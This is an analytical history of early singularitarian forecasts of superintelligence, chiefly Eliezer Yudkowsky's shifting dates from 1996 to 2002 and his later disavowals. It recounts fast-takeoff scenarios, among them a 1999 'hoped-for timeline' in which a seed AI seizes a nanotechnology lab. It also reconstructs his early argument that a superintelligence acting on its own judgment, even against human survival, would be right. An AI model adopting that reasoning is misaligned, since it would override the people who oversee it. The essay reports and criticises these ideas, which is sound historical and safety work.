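# How early singularitarians withdrew, postponed or kept their forecasts of superintelligence

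## What early singularitarians expected, and what counts as a revision

In the 1990s and early 2000s, a small circle of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits) predicted that someone would build an intelligence greater than any human's within years or decades. Many of them also expected such a machine to improve itself so quickly that history as people know it would more or less end. They called this event the singularity. Some of the years they named have passed. A few of the forecasters have since disowned what they wrote, others have moved their dates or stopped giving any, and some still hold much the same view.

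In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology, "and who works to that end". He deliberately replaced an older definition that required only the belief that technological progress would cause a singularity. Many of the forecasts in this report therefore come from people who were trying to make them come true. These people differed a good deal in how they pictured the singularity, and the views Yudkowsky listed range from very fast economic growth that ends poverty to the conversion of the planet's mass into tiny computers.

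### The mailing lists and the Institute

The circle met mostly by e-mail. The Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, started the Extropians list in 1991 to discuss life extension, future technology and anything else its members found exciting. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 256,000 messages in the archive, spanning 20 years. Readers can check these forecasts largely because the messages are public and dated.

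Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was one of the list's most active young writers on AI. In April 1999 he announced a smaller list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible" (Yudkowsky 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians*). His reason was that Extropians kept complaining that the big list had too little practical discussion and too many poor posts, and that nobody on it had the resources to do anything. The SL4 list (short for "Shock Level Four") followed, with its first message on 6 February 2000 according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. One participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people could not think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above what they already knew, and that SL4 was for the most shocking material. The same participant recalls that the main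 subject was artificial general intelligence (AI with the range of a human mind) and whether it would be safe by default. Moderators kept the list to advanced topics.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit. The Institute, now called MIRI, says in its own history that the founders wanted to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to see that such an AI would not automatically share human values, and the Institute turned most of its research to that problem. Its public language changed more slowly. The blog post *The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004) quotes the Institute's description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

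In 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The stated reason for dropping "Singularity" from the name was branding, not a retreat from the forecast. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University had acquired the Institute's annual conference and the two organisations wanted to keep their brands separate. It also said that its mission "remains the same". Yudkowsky did come to dislike the word. On his website he complained of its "unsavory connotations" and told readers to forget it, but then restated the underlying idea.

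Yudkowsky left the fullest record, and five other authors make useful comparisons:

- Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who died in 2024, gave the singularity its name and put rough bounds on its arrival in a 1993 essay.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford, wrote the best-known book on superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every field that matters.
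- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power.
- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, extrapolates exponential trends in technology and dates the singularity to 2045.
- Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long tried to build a general AI himself, was the Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010.

### Singularity, seed AI and takeoff

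"Singularity" here means the creation of intelligence greater than human, together with the break in history that people expect to follow. *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001) traces the word from a mathematical function that goes to infinity, to the centre of a black hole, to Vinge's use of it for the future, and then back to infinities. Vinge argued that once there are minds smarter than the author's, history reaches "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Other people then began plotting curves of computing power or world population and using "singularity" for the point where the curve shot up.

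*Singularity*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, associates three surviving meanings of the term with Kurzweil (accelerating change), Vinge (an event horizon beyond which humans cannot predict) and the statistician I. J. Good (an intelligence explosion). These meanings lend themselves to different sorts of forecast. A forecaster can read a year off a trend curve almost automatically, but Good's argument is about what happens after a certain machine exists and doesn't by itself give a year.

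Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that the better machine could design a better one still. This chain of ever larger improvements is the intelligence explosion. Singularitarians proposed starting the chain early with a seed AI, a program that begins below human level but can redesign itself to become smarter. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky gave the Institute's short definition of seed AI as AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He was confident when he told the Extropians about his guide to building one in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000), writing, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

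A timeline is a forecast of when human-level or greater AI will arrive. AI Impacts gives nearly the same definition in its *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, and adds that people also use the word for the actual length of time until then, which is still unknown.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level. Bostrom's 2014 book sorts takeoffs by length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People commonly use the terms more loosely. A "fast" or "hard" takeoff ("foom" in slang) usually means one that lasts anywhere from hours to months, and people often picture it happening inside a single project.

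Bostrom's model of the process is one line long:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Early on, the effort comes from human programmers. Past a point that Bostrom calls crossover, most of it comes from the AI, so optimization power grows as the AI becomes smarter. If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays level, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than that, and if it rises steeply enough, growth stalls. Most of the dispute over fast takeoff is about these two quantities.

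### Date and speed are separate claims

That equation does not include a calendar year. It allows for human-level AI arriving in 2090 and far surpassing human ability within a week, or arriving in 2010 and improving slowly for thirty years. Someone who predicted in 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010 and far surpass human ability within a week made two claims, and the end of 2010 without human-level AI refuted only the first.

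An old singularitarian calculation shows the same thing. In the message on the word's history, Yudkowsky asked what happens if computing speed doubles every two years and AIs running on those computers start doing the research. The next doubling takes two years, the one after it takes one year, then six months, then three. He and others had speculated, "half-seriously" as he put it, that the process goes to infinity. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), so computing speed would become infinite four years after the AIs take over the research, whether that happens in 2005 or in 2105. The calculation relies on very bold assumptions, but a later start doesn't make them less plausible.

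Some forecasts treated the speed of the transition to superintelligence separately from its date. When someone on the Extropians list asked about surviving the singularity, Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Singularity?* that with a planet-wide network, some seed AI code and a nanotechnology laboratory left online, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". This prediction was about speed and included no year. Ten years later, Bostrom (2009) made the distinction explicit in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He thought human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, but that "however long it takes", the step from there to superintelligence would probably be much quicker, perhaps weeks or hours.

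The separation isn't perfect, since how AI arrives can affect how fast it improves afterwards. Bostrom suggested that a human-level machine might leap ahead by reading the whole internet. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* objected that a machine would surely have read most of the internet on its way to human level, so it would already have made that gain. Someone who watches AI make the easy gains gradually over years therefore learns a little about takeoff as well as about dates, but would learn much less about takeoff from delay alone.

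### Five things to do with an old forecast

An author with an old forecast can withdraw the text, change the date, stop giving dates, reinterpret the claim, or keep it. Different evidence would justify each response, and the same author may well treat a predicted date differently from a predicted speed.

**Withdrawing the text.** A disavowal is a public statement that an earlier text no longer represents its author's views. The broadest example is on Yudkowsky's website, where he calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". A good reason to disavow a text is finding that its reasoning was bad, which can happen well before any forecast date arrives. But a text can also go out of date because plans change. Yudkowsky later added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) saying that much of it had become obsolete because the Institute now existed and, for one thing,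 did not plan to develop its AI by an open-source method. That was a change of strategy, and it does not show when he then expected AI to arrive. An author can also withdraw a text and still hold some of the ideas in it. The web page that disavows Yudkowsky's work from 2002 and earlier still presents Good's idea of an AI that rewrites itself until it reaches superintelligence as the issue that matters.

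**Moving the date.** The clean justification is a changed input. Yudkowsky described a well-known estimate of 2035, which someone had reached by setting Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) against a guess at the processing power that human intelligence needs. By March 2000 he considered it obsolete "on both counts". The method behind such estimates is simple enough to write down:

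arrival = today + doubling time × log₂(power needed / power available)

If a better study of the brain lowers the estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of ten, the forecast date moves about 3.3 doublings earlier, or six and a half years at one doubling every two years. An author who moves a date for this reason can point to the number that changed. But if the hardware arrives on schedule and the AI doesn't, the premise that hardware was the bottleneck has failed, and choosing a later year on the same hardware curve won't correct it.

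A forecaster who always says AI is twenty years off can be coherent. If the chance is a steady 5 percent a year, the expected wait is twenty years, and it is still twenty years after a decade without AI. But hardly anyone knows the yearly chance that exactly, and someone unsure of it should lower their estimate a bit with every year that AI doesn't arrive, so the expected wait slowly grows.

**Ceasing to give dates** makes sense if the author learns that nobody can forecast the arrival well, for instance because similar forecasts have done badly or because the inputs don't determine a date. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. By 2014, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom insisted that he had no strong opinion on the timing. *A Difficult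 Topic* (Bostrom, 2015) recommended a middle course, which is to spread one's probability broadly over many possible dates. This is still a forecast, and later readers can score it if the author writes the numbers down. An author who gives no dates can also be honest, but readers then have no forecast to score.

**Reinterpreting the claim.** Here the author keeps the words but says they were never a plain prediction. The author may say that the year was a project's target date. *The Plan to Singularity* can be read this way, since Yudkowsky presented it as a picture of the "efforts, resources, and actions required". Or the author may say that the claim was a precaution, since preparing for an event doesn't mean predicting it. *Milestones for GISAI*, an SL4 message of August 2001, insisted that programmers finish the work of making an AI friendly before any hard takeoff begins, and argued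 from what a "true-conservative perspective" should assume. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) likewise has a section on assumptions that are "conservative" for this purpose. A reinterpretation is justified if the original text already spoke of targets or safety margins. If the text said flatly that AI would arrive by a certain year, the new reading is an unacknowledged retraction.

Nobody can still keep a forecast of AI by 2000, but a forecast for 2045 has not yet come due. Claims about takeoff apply only once human-level AI exists, so for a long time there was little direct evidence for or against them. Keeping such a claim is reasonable if the argument for it has survived criticism and later events are roughly what its author would have expected. But when there is so little evidence to test a claim, it is also easy to keep it for bad reasons. Bostrom's treatment of his 1998 paper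 is a good model of keeping a text honestly. He left it online and added four dated postscripts between 1998 and 2008, so readers can see both the old forecast and his later comments.

### Calibration, and how little one missed date shows

Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they turn out right. About 70 percent of the things they call 70 percent likely should happen, so they should be wrong about the other 30 percent.

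In 1965 Good attached something like a probability to his date when he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one built the machine in that time, and SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, an entry on a website that logs such predictions, marks the forecast as incorrect. But "more probable than not" could mean 60 percent, and a calibrated person misses about four out of ten forecasts made at 60 percent.

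A hypothetical example shows how far a miss like that should move a reader. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be calibrated or overconfident, and that an overconfident forecaster's "60 percent" events happen only 30 percent of the time. The calibrated forecaster misses with probability 0.4 and the overconfident one with probability 0.7, so one miss raises the chance that the forecaster is overconfident from 50 percent to about 64 percent, a real but small update. If the forecaster had instead claimed 95 percent, and an overconfident forecaster's true rate were 60 percent, the same miss would raise that chance to about 89 percent. The size of the update depends heavily on the stated confidence, which makes it hard to estimate for the early singularitarians, who often gave a year and no probability.

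Five missed forecasts in a row, each made with 60 percent confidence, would raise the probability that the forecaster was overconfident to about 94 percent, provided the forecasts were independent. Dates that one person derives from the same hardware curve in successive years are not independent, because one wrong assumption about hardware would make them all wrong.

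## Yudkowsky's singularity dates, 1996 to 2002

By January 2001 Yudkowsky had moved his guess for the singularity from 2025 to 2008. Most of his reasons concerned his own ideas about how to build a mind, and hardly any concerned what AI programs had done. Other years he named in this period were not forecasts. He hoped for 2005, and he chose 2010 as the target date for a project that he believed had to finish before a different technology wiped out the human race.

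### The calculation that gives 2021

In November 1996, when he was about seventeen, Yudkowsky announced two new web pages that he thought would interest "all humans on the planet Earth" (*Sites*, Yudkowsky 1996). One was "Staring into the Singularity", an essay arguing that people cannot comprehend beings smarter than themselves and that discussing life after the singularity is futile. The announcement included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible, but it did not name a year for the singularity.

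The essay did contain a year, 2021, by the time Papworth (2005) quoted its opening in a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Yudkowsky began with the familiar observation that computing speed doubles every two years. He then restated the doubling time as two years of work, and then as two *subjective* years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them. If the researchers are programs running twice as fast, they get through two years of research in one calendar year. This produces the shrinking intervals described earlier, which add up to four years. To get a date, he started the series when AIs reach human equivalence and told readers to plug in current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power.

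The year of human equivalence follows by subtraction:

2021 = year of human equivalence + (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = year of human equivalence + 4

The calculation puts human-equivalent AI in 2017. The AIs are twice as fast in 2019, four times as fast in 2020 and eight times as fast half a year later. They pass a thousand times their original speed about a day and a half before the series ends.

With D for the doubling time, the earlier formula for arrival dates gains one term:

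singularity = today + D × log₂(brain's power / power available) + 2D

The last term, the runaway series, hardly affects the date. If D is eighteen months instead of two years, the series takes three years instead of four. The date depends almost entirely on the middle term, the wait for computers to catch up with the brain, and the inputs to that term were very uncertain. Yudkowsky (1998) conceded in *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* that a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the power of a human brain, or that an efficient one might reach human-equivalent ability with a tenth of it. If computing power doubles every two years, the first case moves the date from 2021 to about 2034, and the second moves it to about 2014. The date also depends on the doubling time. In the paper on superintelligence discussed earlier, Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁷ operations a second, the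 upper end of the estimates for the brain, in 2015 if speeds doubled every twelve months and in 2024 if they doubled every eighteen.

The formula also assumes that somebody will have the right program ready as soon as the hardware is fast enough, and that computer research consists entirely of thinking, with no waiting for factories or experiments. Yudkowsky himself did not expect events to go this way. In the 1998 analysis, he assumed that a seed AI's hardware would stay roughly fixed in the short term and that the AI would improve mainly by making its own code more efficient. The series in the essay includes faster chips but not better code.

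It isn't clear when Yudkowsky first wrote down 2021. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* places the calculation in 1996, when the essay first appeared, but the version on that list is *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), dated 27 May 2001. Four months earlier, he had told the Extropians that he expected the singularity in 2008. So in 2001, at least, 2021 was the output of a demonstration rather than his best guess, and he followed it with "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

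### Wishes, targets and forecasts

The most obvious wish of the period is the "hoped-for timeline" for the next hundred months, which Yudkowsky (1999, in *>H*) posted in October. Little happens in it until July 2007, when the Singularity Institute (which did not yet exist in October 1999) asks for a day's use of the planet's spare computing power, under a custom of donating idle processors to charity once a month. The seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. It begins wholesale self-modification at nine in the morning and takes control of a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement at ten, and the singularity occurs across the planet at two in the afternoon. This sequence takes five hours, compared with four years in the essay's series. A hundred months from October 1999 end in February 2008, so the title of the discussion probably explains why the timeline ends in 2008.

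His other dated statements are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | Date given | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1 September 1999 | AI in 2020 at the current rate of progress; he would like 2005 | Conditional forecast, and a wish |
| Yudkowsky, 1 January 2000 | 2010, if work starts soon | Target |
| Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity* | 2010, with 2005 preferable; AI in 2020 at the current rate | Target, and a conditional forecast |
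| Yudkowsky, 16 January 2001 | 2008, moved from 2025 | Forecast |
| Yudkowsky, 17 January 2001 | A range that "still goes up to 2020" | Forecast |
| Yudkowsky, 15 October 2001 | Most likely 2008 to 2010; below 5 percent at 2005 and at 2020 | Forecast with probabilities |
| Yudkowsky, 16 October 2001 | Nine-tenths of the probability between 2005 and 2020 | Forecast with probabilities |
| Yudkowsky, 22 January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Forecast |

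The 2020 estimate was a "CRNS" date, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". A CRNS date is when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and nobody stepped in to change it. It also assumes that none of the other technologies on the list has arrived, so the date for AI assumes no computers built with nanotechnology. In the September 1999 message, Yudkowsky wrote that AI researchers would need until 2020 to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things", and he hoped to finish before then.

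*The Plan to Singularity* was Yudkowsky's proposal for doing that. *Timelines* records that the Singularitarian mailing list first heard of it on 17 September 1999, under the title "Creating the Singularity", and that version 1.0 came out on 1 January 2000. Yudkowsky called it "an interventionist timeline" and wrote that 2010 was the probable deadline for getting AI before more destructive technologies, "not the most likely date". He added that nobody could count on finishing by 2005, or on having until 2020.

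Anyone who cites the Plan as a prediction of AI by 2010 has therefore misread it. Its target did still imply a belief that a determined effort could bring AI forward by ten or fifteen years. The lack of AI by the end of 2010 is only weak evidence against that belief, because nobody carried out the effort Yudkowsky described. He wanted an entire AI industry, and he warned that an Institute with a couple of dozen people might not be enough to meet either date.

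### The race with nanotechnology

The other technology was molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines, some of which could copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularised the idea in the 1980s. Yudkowsky feared "grey goo", an uncontrolled spread of self-copying machines, but he thought "nanowar", the large-scale military use of nanotechnology, was more likely and deadlier. In the Plan, he projected that without intervention, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world.

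Yudkowsky dated this danger too. In 1999 he expected nanotechnology no later than 2010 and nanowar before 2015, but seed AI not until 2020. The Plan gives a fuller version of the forecast, starting with Drexler's guess of 2015, from a 1995 article in *Wired*. Yudkowsky interpolated between experts' guesses and adjusted for later developments. He arrived at a 95 percent chance that nanotechnology would come between 2002 and 2020 and a 65 percent chance that it would come between 2007 and 2015, with a midpoint of 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 "or earlier", citing reported breakthroughs and large announced investments.

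With nanotechnology expected in 2010 and AI in 2020, AI would come ten years too late. Other routes to greater-than-human intelligence looked worse to Yudkowsky. He put uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040 and thought it considerably harder to speed up than AI, which was relatively easy to invest in. He set the target of 2005 to 2010 so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology.

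The Plan includes the decision rule behind this. For each action, one multiplies the probability of every possible future by its value and adds up the results:

value of an action = sum over futures of (probability of the future given the action × value of the future)

In Yudkowsky's example, one action leads to nanowar with a probability of 30 percent and to the singularity with a probability of 50 percent, while an alternative lowers these to 20 and 45 percent. If we score the singularity at +1 and nanowar at −1, the first action is worth 0.20 and the alternative 0.25, so the alternative is better even though it makes the singularity less likely. He said he never did the arithmetic himself and that rough relative sizes were enough. He concluded that the size of the shift in probability matters more than the probability itself. By this reasoning, 2010 can be the right year to aim for even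 if success by then is improbable, as long as trying for it makes nanowar sufficiently less likely. His fear of nanotechnology was therefore a reason to aim for an early date, but not evidence that the singularity would come early.

His method was better when he revised the nanotechnology date than in most of his changes to the AI date, because he was responding to outside events. Researchers had spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms and made chemical bonds by mechanical manipulation, and *Time* and *Business Week* were writing about the field. But these feats were very far from machines that build copies of themselves, and press coverage and investment are better evidence of interest in a technology than of how close it is. By 2010 no one had built the kind of molecular nanotechnology he feared, and no one had by 2020 either, when his 95 percent interval ended, so he had moved the date in the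 wrong direction.

He also admitted that he could not find an explanation of the stages nanotechnology would go through, or of what it could do at each stage, and that he found "the specific descent into chaos" hard to visualise. The deadline that set his schedule for AI therefore depended on a forecast about a technology whose development he could not describe.

He also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. The Plan proposes preparatory work on survival stations in space, so that some fraction of humanity would outlive a nanowar. It also proposes designing a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, which would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching more widely on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would supply. He considered that design the best single precaution, because someone could run the program almost as soon as the new computers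 existed, and the dangerous interval before the singularity would be short. By this stage he wrote that the deadline might be closer to 2005, which he called "not impossible, but it's damned tenuous".

### The Plan becomes obsolete because AI looks easier

Yudkowsky marked the Plan as partly obsolete well before he disowned everything dated 2002 or earlier on his website. Part of his note at the top of the Plan reflects the founding of the Institute. He also wrote there that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one "using fewer resources than previously thought".

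In the original Plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, and that earlier AI researchers had adopted theories promising success with a few simple principles because they only had resources for small projects. He proposed spreading the work around. Volunteers would develop an open-source architecture called Aicore and a new programming language called Flare. Companies would adopt the software because it made programming cheaper, an industry would grow up around it, and their money and computing power would carry the work toward a seed AI. In the note he replaced this with three stages of a seed AI designed by one private research team, and said that the AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary.

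So within about a year and a half he went from thinking that no single project could afford to build a mind to thinking that a small team might manage it. His evidence was the second version of his own guide, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. There was no working program, not even a weak one, to show that the problem was easier than he had thought. A better design on paper can be a good reason to lower an estimate of difficulty, but people also tend to underestimate a job most when they have a design and have not yet tried to build it. Yudkowsky did hedge by writing that the old strategies would still serve as a fallback if seed AI proved less tractable than he expected. And when he claimed in the Plan that his existing ideas were enough to reach the singularity, he added that he was sure "we'll look back on that in five years and laugh our heads off".

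This first obsolescence note therefore reflects his growing optimism. Readers can easily mistake it for an early step in his later retreat because he used the same word for both.

### From 2025 to 2008

The same optimism produced the largest change in his dates. On 16 January 2001 Yudkowsky listed for the Extropians some positions he had changed over the years. His answer to whether it might take additional effort to make a superintelligence friendly had gone from no to yes, and his date for the singularity had "moved from 2025 to 2008".

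The next day Fehlinger (2001), who had read Yudkowsky's web pages since 1997, asked him in *What's in store for 2008?* what had changed. Fehlinger remembered an even earlier forecast, of 2035. That may have been the well-known hardware estimate mentioned earlier and not Yudkowsky's own, since AI Impacts credits 2035 to a 1993 message by someone named Eder, who also relied on the growth curve of the human population. Fehlinger guessed that an ordinary desktop computer in 2008 would have a ten-gigahertz chip and gigabytes of memory, and he could not see a singularity coming from such machines. He thought that even all the computers on the planet together would still be too crude to compare with biological machinery. He asked whether Yudkowsky was counting on a breakthrough in software or in hardware.

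Yudkowsky replied with four reasons, and they are very different in kind.

His main one was software. He no longer pictured the singularity as a distant day when the whole human race networked its computers to run a seed AI. He said he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network" (a cluster of ordinary computers). Samantha Atkins, a list member, asked him where the write-up, the project plans and the funding were. Yudkowsky answered on 18 January that he thought he knew how to do it, but had not claimed to have written it down, raised money or hired anyone. No code had been written, with seven years left until 2008, and he listed the steps that had to come before work could start, in order: getting tax-exempt status, producing a design detailed enough for engineers to start on, raising funds and finding the engineers.

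He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude", a factor of one thousand to ten thousand. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so he argued that a brain must do an enormous number of things at once to finish a task quickly, including work that a fast chip could do one step after another. He compared this to a spreadsheet, which would need massive parallel power to run on a 200-hertz processor.

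A changed input like this can justify a new date. His older estimate was that computers would reach human equivalence, at 10¹⁷ operations a second, in 2025. Cutting that requirement by a factor of one thousand removes about ten doublings, and by a factor of ten thousand about thirteen. At two years per doubling, the hardware would be ready between 1998 and 2005, and at eighteen months per doubling, between 2005 and 2010. So if the new estimate was right, hardware was about to stop being the obstacle, or already had, and the date of the singularity depended on when someone would write the program, which can't be predicted from trends in computing speed. His reduced figure was also close to other estimates. It came to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the top of that range is Moravec's estimate, which Bostrom had used as a lower bound. But when Atkins asked for a write-up and some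 peer review, Yudkowsky replied that he was "not making a career out of that argument" and was just making his best guess from the best argument he had.

Only one of his reasons concerned outside events. He said nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and that cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of singularitarian ideas had too, to a lesser extent. He gave no examples or measurements in the message.

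The last reason was that he had started asking a different question. He used to ask, half-jokingly, how ludicrous it was to think that he would ever collect Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked how soon he would have to act to get something done before the singularity arrived. The first question calls for a date by which the singularity will almost certainly have happened, and the second for the earliest date it might happen, so the same person could answer 2025 to the first and 2008 to the second without having changed their mind. Some of the seventeen-year difference may therefore not be a change of belief, and Yudkowsky didn't say how much. He had changed his mind to some extent, because he also told Fehlinger that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

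### The range from 2005 to 2020

In October 2001 Yudkowsky attached probabilities to his dates. Dan Clemmensen, who expected the singularity in 2006, had written on the list that most "mainstream" projections fell between 2020 and 2050 and that Yudkowsky's seemed to be 2008. Yudkowsky replied that he preferred a curve, which peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5 percent at 2005 and at 2020. The curve assumed that there would be no nuclear war or comparable upheaval and that a Singularity Institute existed. The Institute published a similar guess that year, that transhuman AI would arrive between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

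The next day another list member, Eugene Leitl, said that a forecaster who picks 2040 or 2050 can easily avoid looking foolish by escaping into an old people's home or "the dewar", the flask in which cryonics companies store frozen bodies. Yudkowsky agreed that this mattered. He wrote that fear of embarrassment leads people to plan for 2040 when nine-tenths of the probability lies between 2005 and 2020. Without an organised drive for the singularity, he would extend the range to 2025, but no further. He called a singularity in 2050 "absurd" unless war or a violent revolt against technology destroyed the means of reaching it. He wrote that he was exposing himself "to the test of fire" and accepted that he might be wrong.

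Yudkowsky was wrong. His conditions held, since there was no nuclear war and the Institute survived, but 2020 ended without a singularity, an outcome to which he had given roughly 5 percent. As the earlier illustration showed, even a single miss at that level of confidence is substantial evidence of overconfidence, and Yudkowsky, unlike Good, supplied the number himself. He gave no reason for the upper limit in either October message, though the project could easily take thirty years if the design he had on paper turned out not to work.

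Yudkowsky gave the same outer range in January 2002. A correspondent had believed that Yudkowsky was predicting a hard takeoff in 2006, but then found a message from January 2001 in the archives that seemed to place the singularity between 2008 and 2025. The correspondent asked whether anything had changed since. Yudkowsky did not recall the prediction but took the correspondent's word for it. He replied that his current range was 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015".

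This exchange suggests, probably wrongly, that both ends of his range moved earlier within a year. In the message of 16 January 2001, Yudkowsky gave 2008 as his new date and 2025 as his old one, and a day later he told Fehlinger that the range went up to 2020. The upper limit therefore stayed the same all year. If anything moved, it was the likeliest period, which shifted slightly later, from 2008 in January 2001 to 2008–2010 in October and 2008–2015 the following January. Yudkowsky gave no reason for these small changes, and they may only be different ways of summarising the same curve.

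## Marking the early writings obsolete

Within a year of giving that last range, Yudkowsky decided that he was not ready to build an AI. He later put notices on his website withdrawing nearly everything he had written up to then, including the forecasts. In 2008 he explained at length what he saw as his mistake, which was about morality. He had believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good, and therefore that it was right to build one as fast as possible.

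### The notices and their cut-off years

The notice quoted earlier is the broadest and covers everything dated 2002 or earlier. On his home page, Yudkowsky also told readers to assume that "a different person" with the same name had written anything from 2001 or earlier, and he called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call".

Yudkowsky dated neither notice. He must have revised the page with the 2002 cut-off more than once, because he refers there to the Institute by the name it took in 2013 but still describes a book published in 2007 as due in "late 2006". The two cut-offs may differ because he changed his mind late in 2002, which makes that year hard to classify.

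A LessWrong user who compiled a timeline of Yudkowsky's publications put the cut-off later, writing that "to my knowledge" everything on AI before 2006 was obsolete, and explaining that the field moves quickly. Both the year and the explanation are the compiler's. Yudkowsky's own explanation was that his reasoning had been bad.

He also put warnings on individual texts. The one on *The Plan to Singularity* was in place by April 2001 and reflects his growing optimism. *The Singularitarian Principles* had no warning in its April 2001 revision but got one later. According to a LessWrong commenter, the ostensible reason was a few sentences that supported "the Singularity" without specifying a friendly one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a well-designed AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) joked that the text would not become badly obsolete until late June, "when I plan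 to have an unexpected insight". He then added that it had taken two days, though the text was still close to his view.

By his own account, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a book chapter he wrote in 2002, is only partly obsolete. He no longer considers its theory useful for building "de novo AI", meaning AI made from scratch, but he still thinks it is "a decent hypothesis" about how human intelligence evolved.

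### The argument that a superintelligence would be moral

Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation in a series of autobiographical posts in September 2008, including *Raised in Technophilia* on the 17th and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* on the 30th. In them he refers to his younger self in the third person and by year, so "Eliezer1997" is Yudkowsky at about eighteen.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky traced his belief that a superintelligence would be moral to arguments with his parents. When he questioned their religion, they told him that experience mattered more than intelligence and that he would understand when he was older. He concluded that people who play down intelligence don't understand it. Later, someone asked him how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, arguing that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He took this as another case of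 someone playing down intelligence. Moral reasoning plainly requires some intelligence, so he inferred that superintelligence must bring "supermorality".

By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows whether life has any meaning, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others.
2. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero, so this possibility can't favour one action over another. We can therefore plan as if life has meaning.
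3. Humans are still arguing about what the meaning is. The question is probably too hard for them, so someone needs to build a superintelligence to answer it.
4. A superintelligence that works out what is right will do it.
5. Anyone who warns that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must mean either that this would be right or that nothing is right. If nothing is right, then building a superintelligence isn't wrong.

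Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do if anything is, but people might not survive it. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky still allowed that superintelligences might break humans up for spare atoms, and that if they did, "perhaps" they would be right and we would be wrong.

The second step looks like ordinary decision theory. If p is the probability that life has meaning, then:

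advantage of building = p × (advantage if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × (advantage if it has none)

Setting the last advantage to zero leaves only the first term. Its sign is the same whether p is 99 percent or 1 percent, so doubts about whether morality is real can't change the decision. Yudkowsky later noted that the possibility that life has no meaning also cancels if every outcome in that case is worth 100 instead of zero. The argument only needs those outcomes to be equally good.

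In December 1998, Bostrom objected to Yudkowsky that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a mind may recognise what is good without being motivated to do it. He wanted designers to build strong moral drives into a superintelligence and to link them to a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked how Bostrom would define "human", and imagined that a machine with too rigid a definition would forbid people to change and keep them alive forever while they screamed with boredom. He argued that errors in the starting values would either cancel out or grow, and that if they grew, nobody could predict where the AI would end up. He concluded that programmers should tell an AI to look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of them.

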